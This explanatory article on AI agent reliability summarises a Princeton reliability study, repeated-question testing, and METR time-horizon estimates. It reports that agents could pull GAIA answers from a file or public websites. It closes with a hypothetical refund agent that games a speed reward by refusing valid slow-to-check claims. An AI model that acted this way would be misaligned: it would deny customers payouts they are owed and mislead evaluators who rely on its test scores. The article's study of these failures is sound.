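The study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores for all 15 agents. The least and most accurate compare as follows:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
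| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The least accurate agent is probably consistent mostly because it keeps failing. The most accurate agent's confidence roughly matches how often it succeeds overall, but is little better than chance at identifying which answers to check. Predictability accounts for about four fifths of the difference in overall reliability.

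The same dashboard also contains evidence that reliability improves with capability. The six most accurate agents are also the six with the highest overall reliability. The finding that reliability "lags" accuracy is harder to interpret because the two scales are not comparable. An agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves little room for improvement. The separate measures of reliability are therefore more informative than the overall trend.

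In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The dashboard had no results for GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the pattern has continued.

The first version of the study contained a statistical error that gave a task a consistency of 0 unless all five attempts had the same outcome. With the error corrected, an agent that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36 for that task. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test computer or from public websites, and blocked both routes.

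The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one kind of agent software for each, and a single task on τ-bench accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. A language model judged the rule violations. The researchers also switched off deliberate randomness where a model allowed it, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### Would a good enough model be reliable anyway?

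Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficient capability makes reliability redundant. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report certainty every time. But they argue that this matters little in practice, because today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the earlier example shows.

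This is a good argument against dropping the requirement now. The point about harder benchmarks is weaker, because an airline's refund work does not get harder when researchers write a harder benchmark. The airline needs to know how close to perfect a better model gets on the same work, and two other lines of research help answer that.

### Asking easy questions repeatedly

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in each family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. The researchers gave each of the 544 questions to 18 models six times, without letting the models use tools.

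The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on this measure.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in four tries | Right four times out of four | All 16 answers right |
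|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some decline is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times instead of once. If the five best models' errors were independent, they would have only about a 60 per cent chance of 16 correct answers, given their single-try accuracy. They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions.

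GPT-6.2 Astra resembles the first agent in the earlier example. The share of questions it got right on every attempt was almost as large as the share it got right at least once, so it nearly always failed on the same few questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is more like the second agent, because its answers to many questions changed between attempts.

Testing a model repeatedly on one version of a question can miss failures on other versions. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four versions, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. A company that tested only one of the other three might wrongly conclude that its model could do the task.

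These results support the claim that better models are more reliable on fixed tasks. The most accurate models generally had the smallest gap between getting at least one answer in a family right and getting all 16 right. The gap ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. However, reliability also depends on how people run a model. When the researchers made GPT-6.2 Astra reason less, its single-try accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, but its chance of getting all 16 answers right fell from 92 to 74 per cent. A company that made this change to save money might see little difference in an ordinary accuracy test.

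More reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, its score on the strict measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision tasks. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

The exam makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent, because the human volunteers were not asked to answer the other versions or to repeat a question. Working without tools, the volunteers got 91 per cent of the original questions right on one attempt, which is below the best models' accuracy.

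### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures capability by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and records how often an agent succeeds. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

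An AI agent's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent gives about half a minute. This last figure is only a rough guide, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, which a simple curve cannot show.

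METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is presumably for 50 per cent success, METR's usual headline measure. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50 and 80 per cent horizons still held, GPT-6 Astra would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about seven hours.

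As a model's time horizon grows, it should also fail less often on tasks of a fixed length. If GPT-5's horizon doubled and its curve kept the same shape, its success rate on a 25-minute task would rise from 80 to about 88 per cent. After four doublings, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the rate would be about 97 per cent. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

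Greater capability has probably made agents more reliable at tasks they could already do. But even a failure rate of 3 per cent is high for an agent that works alone, and companies also give more capable agents longer tasks. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, whether that length is two hours or a week.

The estimates for long tasks are uncertain:

- Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.
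- In January 2026, METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of them and estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks.
- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

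Progress is also less clear on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the agent reliability study, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. People may also find it harder to notice when an agent has failed at such tasks.

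### A dependable agent with the wrong goal

Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while it pursues goals that conflict with what its user wants.

Suppose an airline wants its refund agent to pay valid claims, but trains it with a score that rewards closing cases quickly. The agent learns to refuse any claim that would take a long time to check. In tests that use only simple claims, it will be right on every attempt, however customers word their claims, and its high confidence will be justified. But it will also consistently refuse valid claims that take a long time to check.
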